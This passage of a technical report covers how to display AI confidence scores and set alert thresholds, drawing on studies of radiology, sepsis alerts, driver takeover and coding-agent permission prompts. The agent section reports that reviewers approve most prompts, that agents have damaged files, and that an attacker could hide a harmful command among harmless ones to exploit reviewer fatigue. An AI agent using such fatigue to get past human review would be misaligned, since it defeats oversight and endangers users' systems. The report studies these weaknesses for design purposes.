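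The correction therefore helps but leaves more than half of the error. Even this result is somewhat favourable, because the correction used the new site's true resistance rate, which a hospital would have to estimate from past records. In a separate simulation with a resistance rate of 40%, the median error fell from 20 points to 6. But the simulation held the scores within resistant and susceptible cases fixed, so it could not test the assumption that they stay the same.

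The correction does not change the ranking of cases, so the area under the curve stays the same. An assessor who receives only that figure cannot tell whether anyone has adjusted the scores for the local population.

Good calibration does not make a score useful. In a clinic where 1% of patients have the condition, a model that gave every patient a score of 1% would be perfectly calibrated but no help. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues found a similar problem with three of their models. More than 95% of the samples were susceptible to the antibiotic, so recommending it every time met the target of 95% correct without using the model.

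### From a probability to a decision

A statistician would choose an action by considering both the probability *p* that the patient has the condition and how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that missing the condition is 19 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary follow-up scan. The scan is then worthwhile if 19 × *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is true when *p* is above 5%, so a patient with a probability of 8.3% should have the scan.

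This creates a risk when a hospital corrects the display. A radiologist who sees "8%" may consider it low and send the patient home. The uncorrected "90%" would have led to the right scan for the wrong reason, although it might also have led to unnecessary treatment.

Experts do not reliably weigh probabilities in this way. In a 2023 experiment, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz gave professional radiologists AI-generated probabilities. According to *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the radiologists knew that the scores were well calibrated, but many overrode confident predictions with less accurate judgements of their own. On average, the predictions did not improve their performance. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and ignored the overlap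 between the model's information and their own.

The overlap matters because counting the same evidence twice can greatly inflate a probability. Suppose that, in the emergency department with a prevalence of 10%, the model's score has a likelihood ratio of 9 and a radiologist sees a faint line that multiplies the odds of the condition by four. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the combined ratio is 36 and the probability is 80%. But if the model reacted to the same faint line, the radiologist's observation adds almost nothing and the probability stays near 50%, even though the score is the same.

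A radiologist can also count prevalence twice, by discounting a score because the condition is rare when the software has already adjusted for that. The display should therefore state whether the score accounts for prevalence in the local population.

Some people misunderstand what the number refers to. Warren, Eser and colleagues (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026) interviewed eight users of AI chatbots about confidence indicators. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to check it again. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each reading is, but a test team can look for these specific misunderstandings.

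The confidence score may also be least informative when the operator and the model disagree, which is when the operator needs it most. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied experienced trivia players who answered a question and then saw the answers of two AI teammates with confidence scores. When the players and the AI disagreed, the AI's confidence predicted which answer was right little better than chance. On one question, one AI teammate gave a wrong answer with 93% confidence and the other gave the right answer with 87%. Different developers had built the AI systems, so their scores had no common scale. A hospital that buys models from several vendors may have the same problem. Assessors should ask for calibration results for the cases where operators and the model disagree, as well as for all cases.

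### Ways to present uncertainty

A developer can present the same score in several ways, or leave it out.

| Display | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number, such as "8%" | Operators can compare it with a threshold, and assessors can check it against outcomes | People interpret it in different ways |
| Verbal label, such as "low confidence" | Quick to read | The same words suggest different probabilities to different people |
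| Colour band | Easy to see in a long list | Hides differences within a band and exaggerates those at its edges |
| Set of possible answers | Shows which alternatives to consider | Long sets are hard to use |
| Abstention, where the model gives no answer when unsure | Operators cannot rely on a weak output | Leaves operators with the hardest cases, and a blank may look like a negative result |
| No confidence shown | Nothing to misread | Strong and weak outputs look the same |

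Wording can strongly affect how confident a system seems. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), where 210 participants rated an AI helper's apparent confidence, hedged wording lowered the average rating from about 85 to 58 out of 100. A developer who rewrites a product's messages can therefore change what users believe about a model without changing the model.

Simple indicators had much smaller effects in an experiment by Warren and colleagues with 5,151 US adults. Each participant saw one chatbot answer with a confidence label, a percentage, a more prominent confidence bubble, sources, sources with confidence wording, or no indicator. Indicators of high confidence raised perceived accuracy only from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. Labels produced slightly more trust than percentages, even though most interviewees had preferred percentages. The differences between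 indicators disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. The experiment is weak evidence for choosing a clinical display because participants rated a single answer and made no decisions based on it.

Showing a confidence label beside a forecast probability can change people's decisions. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) describes experiments in which people used risk forecasts to decide whether to turn something off. When the forecaster's confidence was low, participants were generally more likely to turn it off at a forecast risk of 25%, but less likely at 50% and 75%. They seem to have trusted the probability less because of the label. A screen that shows "70%, low confidence" could therefore lead an operator to discount a probability that already includes the uncertainty. Showing the label as a symbol instead of text made no clear difference.

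Colour makes small differences near a boundary look important. If red starts at 70%, scores of 69% and 71% look different while 71% and 99% look the same. Colours may also have established meanings, as red and amber do for warnings and cautions in an airliner.

A set of possible answers suits questions with many alternatives. A second group of models from Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues ranks the organisms likely to be causing an infection. The right organism was among the top three in 51% to 83% of cases, depending on the type of sample and the setting. A doctor who assumed the list always included it could be wrong almost half the time, so the screen should give the list's success rate. A list that grows with uncertainty also shows how confident the model is, which a list of fixed length does not. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has a pneumothorax, an uncertain set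 contains both answers, which amounts to abstaining.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 100 students, in five groups of 20, each attempted ten difficult visual puzzles. The group working alone got 24.6% right. The other four groups saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with probabilities, a written explanation or a heatmap, and got between 53.5% and 60.5% right. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four displays, which is an argument for not showing confidence when it has no demonstrated benefit.

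Cohen and colleagues then calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if the AI's answer had counted only when its top two probabilities were far apart, and the student's answer had counted otherwise. This suggests that withholding weak outputs could help, but the researchers calculated this figure afterwards from the same responses. The rule also replaced the student's answer with the AI's when the probabilities were far apart, which ordinary abstention would not do.

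Uncertainty displays can make users less confident, but this is not necessarily a fault. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants were less confident in their decisions when they saw the forecast's uncertainty. Their confidence was not significantly related to their performance, so a developer who chose the display that made users most confident would have had no evidence that it led to better schedules.

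### Heatmaps and explanations

Many products also try to show why the model reached its answer, using a written explanation or a heatmap that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Either could help an operator recognise an error, such as mistaking a fold of skin for a collapsed lung, but it could also make a wrong answer more convincing.

In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students answered up to 16 visual puzzles in three steps. They gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer, and then saw a written explanation or a heatmap. They could change their answer after each step.

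| Step | Correct answers | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation or heatmap | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved accuracy, but the explanation only made the students more confident. The sample was small, so a modest effect of the explanation on accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

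The result was different for logic questions from a law-school admission test. Among 80 other students, those who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, compared with 72.5% for those who also saw a written explanation. The AI was right on 60% of the questions. The results for the two tasks may differ because people can check a verbal argument against a verbal question more easily than they can check a description of a visual pattern. However, the tasks also used different AI models, and the explanations may have differed in quality.

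Explanations do not always raise confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the type of explanation had no effect on participants' confidence in their decisions, but they were more confident when the AI's certainty was high. Showing uncertainty can increase confidence in the AI. Participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) rated their confidence in the AI's answers at 3.52 out of 5 when the display showed uncertainty for separate relations in the AI's reasoning, compared with 3.24 in the basic condition. Their confidence in their own answers was lower with that display, at 4.09 compared with 4.28.

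The evidence closest to medical imaging comes from Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. They asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to look for abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand, giving each participant three of 21 examinations. Participants first judged the images alone, then with a heatmap, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

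When an abnormality was present, accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after the heatmap, then rose to 72.4% after the diagnosis and percentage. Both changes were statistically significant. However, a table in the same article gives a smaller fall, from 62.7% to 58.5%. Across all examinations, accuracy barely changed after the heatmap, from 52.2% to 52.8%, and rose to 60.6% after the diagnosis.

The improvement at the end is not good evidence for showing percentages, because the diagnosis and percentage appeared together and the diagnosis alone may have caused the improvement. They also always came last, after participants had seen every image in the examination. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 62.3% with no AI feedback to 57.5% at the end. The AI had given one of its wrong diagnoses 99.3% confidence. Participants used their own devices, often phones, so their accuracy was probably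 lower than it would be in a hospital.

During the experiment, trust fell by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 5 among both students and qualified radiographers, even though their overall accuracy was higher after the AI's feedback. A questionnaire about trust would therefore have been a poor substitute for measuring how accurate their diagnoses were.

### The calibrated number or an adjusted one

If people predictably misuse a correct probability, a developer could change the displayed number to produce better decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou argued in 2022 that uncalibrated models can improve collaboration between people and AI. They found that presenting an AI model as more confident than it was could make people's final decisions more accurate, according to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025).

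Nizri and colleagues base their own adjustment on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make decisions under risk. According to the theory, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher:

w(*p*) = *p*^γ / [*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ]^(1/γ)

Here *p* is the stated probability, w(*p*) is the weight people give it, and γ describes how strong the distortion is. With γ = 0.71, a value from earlier research on people in the United States, people treat a stated 90% as about 79% and a stated 10% as about 17%. The adjustment reverses this, so a prediction of 80% would appear as about 91% and a prediction of 10% as about 5%.

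The researchers tested the adjustment with 150 people who saw rain forecasts and 175 who saw predictions about loans. Each person considered 20 cases and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity or approve a loan. Different groups saw uncalibrated, calibrated or adjusted predictions, and a control group saw predictions unrelated to the outcomes.

Calibration alone barely changed how closely participants' ratings followed the predictions. Adjusting the calibrated numbers made the ratings follow the predictions significantly more closely in both tasks. Participants' stated trust did not differ significantly between the real models.

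Calibration may still be useful. The uncalibrated models had an average error of only 9 percentage points for rain and 6 for loans, so people may not have noticed the improvement. The researchers measured agreement with the predictions, which does not show whether the adjustment led to better decisions. Closer agreement is harmful when the model is wrong and the person has good reason to doubt it.

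One objection to adjusted numbers is that people may learn to correct for the adjustment. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this in *Learning to Trust* with 200 participants. In each of 50 trials, participants saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the result. The numbers of dots were actually equal, so only the confidence score could help.

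| Confidence signal | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong | 42% | 69% |

Participants learned to correct for confidence that was too high or too low, but many could not adapt to the reversed signal. In that group, 44% still had an accuracy of 60% or less over the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. Li and Steyvers describe the learning with this model:

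log-odds of perceived accuracy = *b* + *w* × log-odds of stated confidence

The value *b* represents general trust in the AI, and *w* represents how strongly people respond to its confidence. People who faced an overconfident AI mainly had to lower *b*. Those who faced the reversed signal had to make *w* negative, which meant abandoning the belief that a more confident AI is more likely to be right.

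If users learn to discount inflated scores, the adjustment gradually stops working, and a number that suits new users will mislead experienced ones. An update that recalibrates the model can also mislead users who are accustomed to its old scores. Suppose users have learned that an overconfident model is usually right only when its score is above 75%. If the update lowers that threshold to 50%, users who keep the old rule will reject many correct outputs scored between 50% and 75%.

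This stability objection is weaker where operators get little feedback. Li and Steyvers gave participants the answer after every trial, while a radiologist may wait weeks for it or never receive it. The task was also unusually easy to learn, because an ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. In a hospital, people might take a long time to learn to discount an inflated score.

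Without that learning, however, the honesty objection is stronger. A radiologist might copy an adjusted "91%" into a report, where another doctor or the patient would take it as a real probability. A patient with a 10% chance of cancer would see "5%". A developer's secret change to the number is also hard to reconcile with the EU AI Act, which requires that users of high-risk systems be able to interpret the output.

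Supporters of adjustment can rightly reply that no display is neutral, since even a change of wording affects people's judgements, but a developer can influence decisions without showing a false number. For example, the screen could say "8%: above the 5% level at which this hospital recommends a scan". This leaves the probability unchanged and openly corrects the mistake of treating 8% as too low to matter. Showing the threshold is the better default, particularly because the evidence from Nizri and colleagues comes from members of the public making imaginary decisions about rain and loans.

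### A test for the user's calibration

Developers sometimes treat evidence about a model as evidence about its users. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, present a system that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship refuels. They write that its well-calibrated uncertainty estimates "allow operators to judge the reliability of each forecast". Their results measure the accuracy of the forecasts, but not whether operators can judge reliability from the estimates. That is an operator assumption, and it has to be tested with operators.

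For a medical product, a test team could recruit typical users and show them cases with known outcomes on the final display. The team should ask three questions separately, because each can reveal a different problem:

- **Without the image:** "Of 100 patients with this display, how many have the condition?" Wrong answers mean that users misunderstand the score.
- **With the image:** "How likely is it that this patient has the condition?" Wrong estimates here may mean that users ignore the score or count the same evidence twice.
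- **With the image:** "What would you do next?" The team compares the answers with the probability at which the action becomes worthwhile.

The team can then calculate an error for users in the same way as for the model. It groups the cases into score bands and finds the gap between the users' average estimate and the observed frequency in each band. It then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases. Li and Steyvers use a similar measure, comparing how often the AI was right at each confidence level with how often participants believed it was right. Here is an invented result with the same number of cases in each band:

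| Displayed probability | Patients with the condition | Users' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% |
| 90% | 90% | 75% |

The model's calibration error is zero, but the users' error is about 12 percentage points. Further calibration of the model could not fix this, so the team would have to change the display or the users' training. Conversely, if 25%, 55% and 75% of the patients had the condition, the model would be badly calibrated, but its users would have learned to correct for it.

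A user's estimate for one patient may reasonably differ from the score, because the user can also see the image. Users' average estimates should still match the observed frequencies. The team should report how much estimates vary between users, since an average can look right when half the users estimate far too high and half far too low.

If half the patients in the test have the condition, users may conclude that it is common and let that affect their answers. The team can avoid this by drawing cases at random from each score band in the clinic's own records. In the clinic from the first example, 60 cases from the top band would include about five patients with the condition, so the score would mean the same in the test as it does in the clinic. The team should give users no feedback during the test, because they could learn the score's meaning from it. The team should repeat the test after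 several weeks of normal use to check whether users' understanding has changed.

The answers may show that users understand a score but still act on it wrongly. For example, a radiologist may correctly say that about 8% of patients with a given score have the condition, but not order the scan that the hospital recommends above 5%. The score then needs no adjustment, and the team should test whether showing the 5% threshold beside it changes the decision.

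## Deciding how often to alert

Many systems never show the operator most of their scores. They interrupt with a sound, a message or a request only when a score passes a threshold. A threshold that looks excellent on the model's test curve can still produce an alarm that people ignore.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and the event it detects occurs in 1 of every 1,000 checks. In 100,000 checks there are 100 events, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 checks without an event. Only 95 of the 1,094 alerts, or about 9%, are correct.

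In a hospital ward with 20 patients, software that checked each patient every 15 minutes would make 960 checks in a 12-hour shift. Staff would get about 11 alerts per shift, or about one every 65 minutes, and about ten of them would be false. More frequent checks could make this worse. If the software checked every minute and each check had the same independent chance of a false alarm, there would be 144 false alarms per shift for the same single event. Successive scores for one patient are usually similar, so the real increase would be smaller.

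Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, applied this reasoning to cars. Collisions are so rare that most warnings will be false even if the detector is sensitive and has a low false-alarm rate. They added that experience with other technologies confirmed that drivers dislike false warnings.

Moving the threshold trades false alarms against misses. The table assumes that the detector's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for checks with the event and one for checks without it.

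| False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Alerts per shift | Events missed in 100 shifts | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 51 | 1 | 2% |
| 1% | 95% | 11 | 5 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 81% | 1.8 | 19 | 45% |
| 0.01% | 60% | 0.7 | 40 | 86% |

All four rows lie on the same curve, and the area under it is above 0.99. The curve's horizontal axis shows false-positive rates from 0% to 100%, so the last three rows all fall within its first hundredth. A developer looking at the curve could easily miss the difference between 11 alerts per shift and fewer than two.

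A miss is usually worse than a false alarm, which is a good reason to prefer a low threshold. But the table counts an event as caught when the alarm sounds, whether or not anyone acts. If staff act on every real alert at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they catch 81 events in 100 shifts. At 1%, they have to act on at least 85% of the real alerts to do as well. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, a paper on cockpit alerts about nearby air traffic, cites work by Sorkin and Woods showing that a person with an alarm may outperform a person alone only when the false-alarm rate is relatively low.

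### Compliance and reliance

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer) distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is not taking precautions while it is silent. In principle, compliance should depend on how often alerts are correct, and reliance on how often silence is correct. In the ward example, silence is correct more than 99.99% of the time, so staff would have good reason to rely on it even if they doubted the alerts.

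People do not fully separate compliance from reliance. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students track a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, one had an alarm that gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials, and one had an alarm that missed 32 of 40 failures.

| Alarm | Average time to respond to a real alert |
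|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.41 seconds |
| Many misses | 0.37 seconds |
| Many false alarms | 1.69 seconds |

Students without an alarm took 0.91 seconds to report the same failures, so the alarm with many false alerts was worse than no alarm. It also made students track the target less accurately while it was silent, because they kept checking the gauge. False alarms therefore damaged both compliance and reliance, while misses damaged only reliance.

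One explanation is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), tested this with 60 students who searched blurred images for a digit. A red or green cue appeared before every image, and students learned after each trial whether they had been right, which made both kinds of error equally visible. False alarms still affected how students responded to both cues. When 75% of the red cues were correct, students did not rely on the green ones at all, although 90% of the green cues were correct.

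Both experiments used events that occurred in half of the trials. In the test by Dixon and colleagues, even the alarm with many false alerts was correct 56% of the time, far more often than the alarm on the imagined ward. The results are good evidence about the direction of the effect, but they can't be used to predict the response rate in a real workplace. People also don't always learn to ignore a bad alarm. In Meyer's earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), students kept responding to uninformative warnings until the end.

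### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a model in 2018 that predicts sepsis from patients' records. An outside evaluation of 38,455 hospitalizations found that the model detected 33% of cases and had a positive predictive value of 12%, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts in 2023. The commentary takes this figure from another source and attributes it to workload as well as to the model.

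Some correct alerts were also useless because a doctor had already ordered a blood culture. According to the same commentary, the model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 53% when the evaluation was limited to data from before the order. Alerts that come after the order count as successes in the test, even though they only interrupt staff on the ward.

Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92. At thresholds that detected 60% of cases, the second version's positive predictive value was 13% to 26% and the first version's was 7% to 14%.

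The score needed to reach that sensitivity was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, on a scale of 0 to 100. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore get far more alerts than it expected, or miss far more cases.

These percentages count each visit once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold, staff would have had to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap at three hospitals near Boston, using the version without local tuning. The model produced six false alerts per true one when each hospitalization was counted once, and 24 when each prediction was counted. The area under the curve fell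 from 0.86 to 0.62. An assessor should ask whether a developer counted visits or predictions, because the staff's workload depends on the number of alerts.

Clinicians responded much more often to TREWS, a sepsis system developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS produced 31,591 alerts in 469,419 hospital visits. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. The system detected 82% of sepsis cases. The 38% figure is not directly comparable with the Epic figures because it depends on the clinicians' own judgement. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had a mortality rate 3.3 percentage points lower, but response times were not randomized. Clinicians may have responded faster on less busy wards, where patients would have received better care anyway.

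Even alerts that are usually wrong can improve care. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reviews two randomized studies. In a Thai hospital, an alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. In a US emergency department, an alert that also notified a pharmacist cut the median wait from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, which combined 18 studies of mortality, found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts, although this could partly reflect other improvements in care. A low positive predictive value is therefore a reason to measure what staff do, but it isn't enough to justify switching the alert off.

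### Permission prompts from AI agents

AI coding agents write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Many ask for permission before certain actions. These requests work as alerts, because the developer has to pick out the rare dangerous command from a long series of harmless ones.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This does not prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if one command in 1,000 were dangerous.

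An experiment gives stronger evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers knew that the work was a study and that the code was not their own, so they may have been less careful than usual. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been faster, less careful workers from the start.

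Anthropic's automated check, a classifier that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The company used these results to justify making the check the default, so it had an interest in the check comparing well. A block rate also means little without the rate of false blocks. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for safety analysts to treat a permission prompt as a dependable barrier.

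People who are careful in one task are not necessarily careful in another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices did this more often than others, which suggests that awareness alone does little to prevent it.

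The prompts are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effect clear. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

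Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how fatigue could affect the best number of prompts. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity *C*, and then becomes less reliable with each further review:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − *C*))

With a capacity of 25 and 125 difficult actions, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw everything. This fell to 42%, the lowest figure, when the reviewer saw only 64% of the actions. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, so the 64% is not a recommendation. But the simulation shows how a stricter alert policy can let more dangerous actions through, and how an attacker could hide one harmful command behind many harmless ones.

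### Comparing the remedies

Graded alerts use different signals for strong and weak evidence. In the ward example, an urgent alarm at a false-positive rate of 0.01% would catch 60 of every 100 events and be correct 86% of the time. The software could put the remaining alerts, down to the 1% threshold, on a list that staff review when they have time. Of the list's 1,024 entries, 35 (about 3%) would be real events. Grading keeps the urgent alarm credible, but staff may stop reading the list, which would contain over a third of the events.

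Requiring a second test to confirm each alert can remove many false alerts. Suppose the second test detects 90% of real events, has a false-positive rate of 10%, and makes its errors independently of the first detector. The 1,094 alerts would fall to about 185, of which 86 would be real. Raising the first detector's threshold until its false-positive rate is 0.1% would give almost the same number of alerts, 81 of them real, so the second test would catch only five more real events. The gain would be smaller if both tests relied on the same evidence.

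TREWS alerted only after a sign of organ dysfunction, a change its developers made after feedback from clinicians. This may partly explain the high response rate, but TREWS differed from Epic's model in many other ways. *Impact of a Sepsis Quality Improvement Initiative on Clinical and Operational Outcomes* describes a Louisiana hospital that instead follows its sepsis alerts with a blood test, which rates sepsis as "unlikely", "possible" or "probable". Waiting for confirmation delays the warning, which matters most in driving, where the driver needs enough time to act.

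Grouping replaces several alerts with one. It suits cases where a single fault sets off many warnings, as on the 737 MAX, or where one patient keeps crossing the threshold. Wong and colleagues suggest putting such a patient on a watchlist, because counting sepsis at any later point in the stay reduced the number of alerts per case to between four and eight. A developer using a coding agent can approve a whole plan instead of each command. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. This is encouraging, but it does not show that users would notice a dangerous step in a plan, because they may just disagree with plans more often.

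Rate limits have the weakest support. Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing an alert for eight hours after it sounds would greatly reduce the number of alerts but not make them more accurate. In data from Tuttle and colleagues, the same rule lowered the area under the curve from 0.62 to 0.53, which is hardly better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that early false alerts in patients who later developed sepsis had silenced later, correct ones. A safer rule would allow a new alert within the eight hours if the score rose by a large amount, though a hospital would have to test that too.

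Another option is to alert only when the model and the operator disagree, as "safety net" alerts do in mammography. Suppose the ward's clinicians have already recognised 60 of the 95 real events the model flags, and suspected an event in few of the false alarms. Removing the alerts where they agree with the model leaves 35 real events among about 1,000 alerts. The share of correct alerts falls from 9% to 3%, although each correct alert is now more useful. This option therefore works best with a high threshold, and its developer should report how many decisions it corrects.

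Software can also use a user's past approvals to learn which prompts to omit. This calls for caution because repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than trust. In *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), a study of software practitioners, participants described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. A system that learned from those clicks would remove prompts that people had stopped reviewing.

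### Setting a threshold

To set a threshold, the team needs local data, a limit on workload, and an estimate of the consequences of each type of error. The ward example shows the steps.

1. **Run the model silently.** The team records every score for several weeks without showing alerts, then counts the alerts, real events and misses that each threshold would have produced per shift. It counts repeated alerts separately.
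2. **Set a workload limit.** If checking a patient takes five minutes and a nurse can spare 30 minutes in a shift, the limit is six alerts. The team should use a busy shift, and include alerts from other systems that the same nurse has to answer.
3. **Compare the costs at the margin.** Suppose clinicians judge a missed event to be 200 times as bad as a false alarm. Moving from a false-positive rate of 0.1% to 1% adds about 65 false alarms for each extra event caught, so it is worthwhile. Moving from 1% to 5% adds about 1,000 for each extra event, so it is not.
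4. **Resolve the conflict.** The costs favour 11 alerts per shift, but the nurse can handle six. A false-positive rate of 0.5% gives about six alerts and a sensitivity of 92%, which means three more missed events in 100 shifts. The hospital can accept those misses, assign more staff, or add a confirming signal.
5. **Measure the response.** The team introduces the alert on a few wards and records how often staff act on real alerts, and how quickly. The useful figure is sensitivity multiplied by that response rate. If staff act on 90% of real alerts at six per shift but only 70% at 11, they catch 83 events in 100 shifts with the higher threshold and 67 with the lower one.

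The safety analysis should use the figure from step 5 instead of the model's sensitivity. The team should repeat the measurement after several months, because a new alert may get more attention than a familiar one.

Staff often show that a threshold is too low by dismissing alerts within a second or two, acknowledging them in batches, or finding ways to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether people disagree with an agent less often over time or as its work becomes more complex. Less disagreement could also mean that the agent has improved, so the team should check a sample of the approved actions. Staff who keep checking patients while the alarm is silent may have stopped relying on it because of false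 alarms, even if they still answer every alert.

A threshold that is too high is harder to notice because missed events produce no alert. The team has to look for events that staff found without an alert, and for alerts that arrived after treatment had begun. If nearly every alert is correct, the team should check how many events the detector is missing. In the ward example, the threshold at which 86% of alerts are correct misses 40 of 100 events.

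## Warning drivers in time and showing who is driving

A driver who takes every alert seriously can still crash if an alert comes too late. Drivers also need to know which parts of the driving the car is handling so they can tell when to act. Both problems arise in partial automation, which the engineering society SAE International calls Level 2. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, while the driver watches the road and must be ready to step in at any moment.

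### A time budget for a warning

Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h, or 67 mph) approaches a stationary vehicle. The driver takes three seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road.

distance needed = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

The car covers 90 metres while the driver reacts and another 64 while it brakes, or 154 metres in total. At 30 m/s that distance takes 5.1 seconds, so a later warning cannot prevent the collision by braking alone. The budget depends heavily on the reaction time:

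| Driver's reaction time | Distance needed | Latest useful warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 109 metres | 3.6 seconds ahead |
| 3 seconds | 154 metres | 5.1 seconds ahead |
| 6 seconds | 244 metres | 8.1 seconds ahead |
| 10 seconds | 364 metres | 12.1 seconds ahead |

The sensors have to detect the obstacle even earlier. If the software takes a second to confirm it, the three-second driver needs 184 metres. A moving obstacle is much easier to avoid, because only the difference in speed matters. If the vehicle ahead is travelling at 20 m/s, the same driver needs a gap of about 37 metres.

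Automatic braking needs less distance because no driver has to react first. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), a report on two Ford crashes, the NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 62 mph and braking at 1 g must start braking about 45 metres before a stationary vehicle. A driver who takes three seconds to react would need about 138 metres from that speed. Sensors that recognise an obstacle at 60 metres therefore leave enough distance for automatic braking but not for a driver to respond to a warning.

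### How long drivers take

The three seconds are an operator assumption, and measured times vary widely. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control at 70 mph when nothing dangerous was happening. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, typically about 4.5 seconds when they had been watching the road and about 6 when they had been reading.

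*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies, found that drivers took control faster in urgent situations and when the takeover request came with a sound or vibration. They took longer when they had been holding a device or looking at another task. Drivers who had already been through a takeover in the same experiment were also faster, so a study that averages repeated trials will underestimate how long a surprised driver needs.

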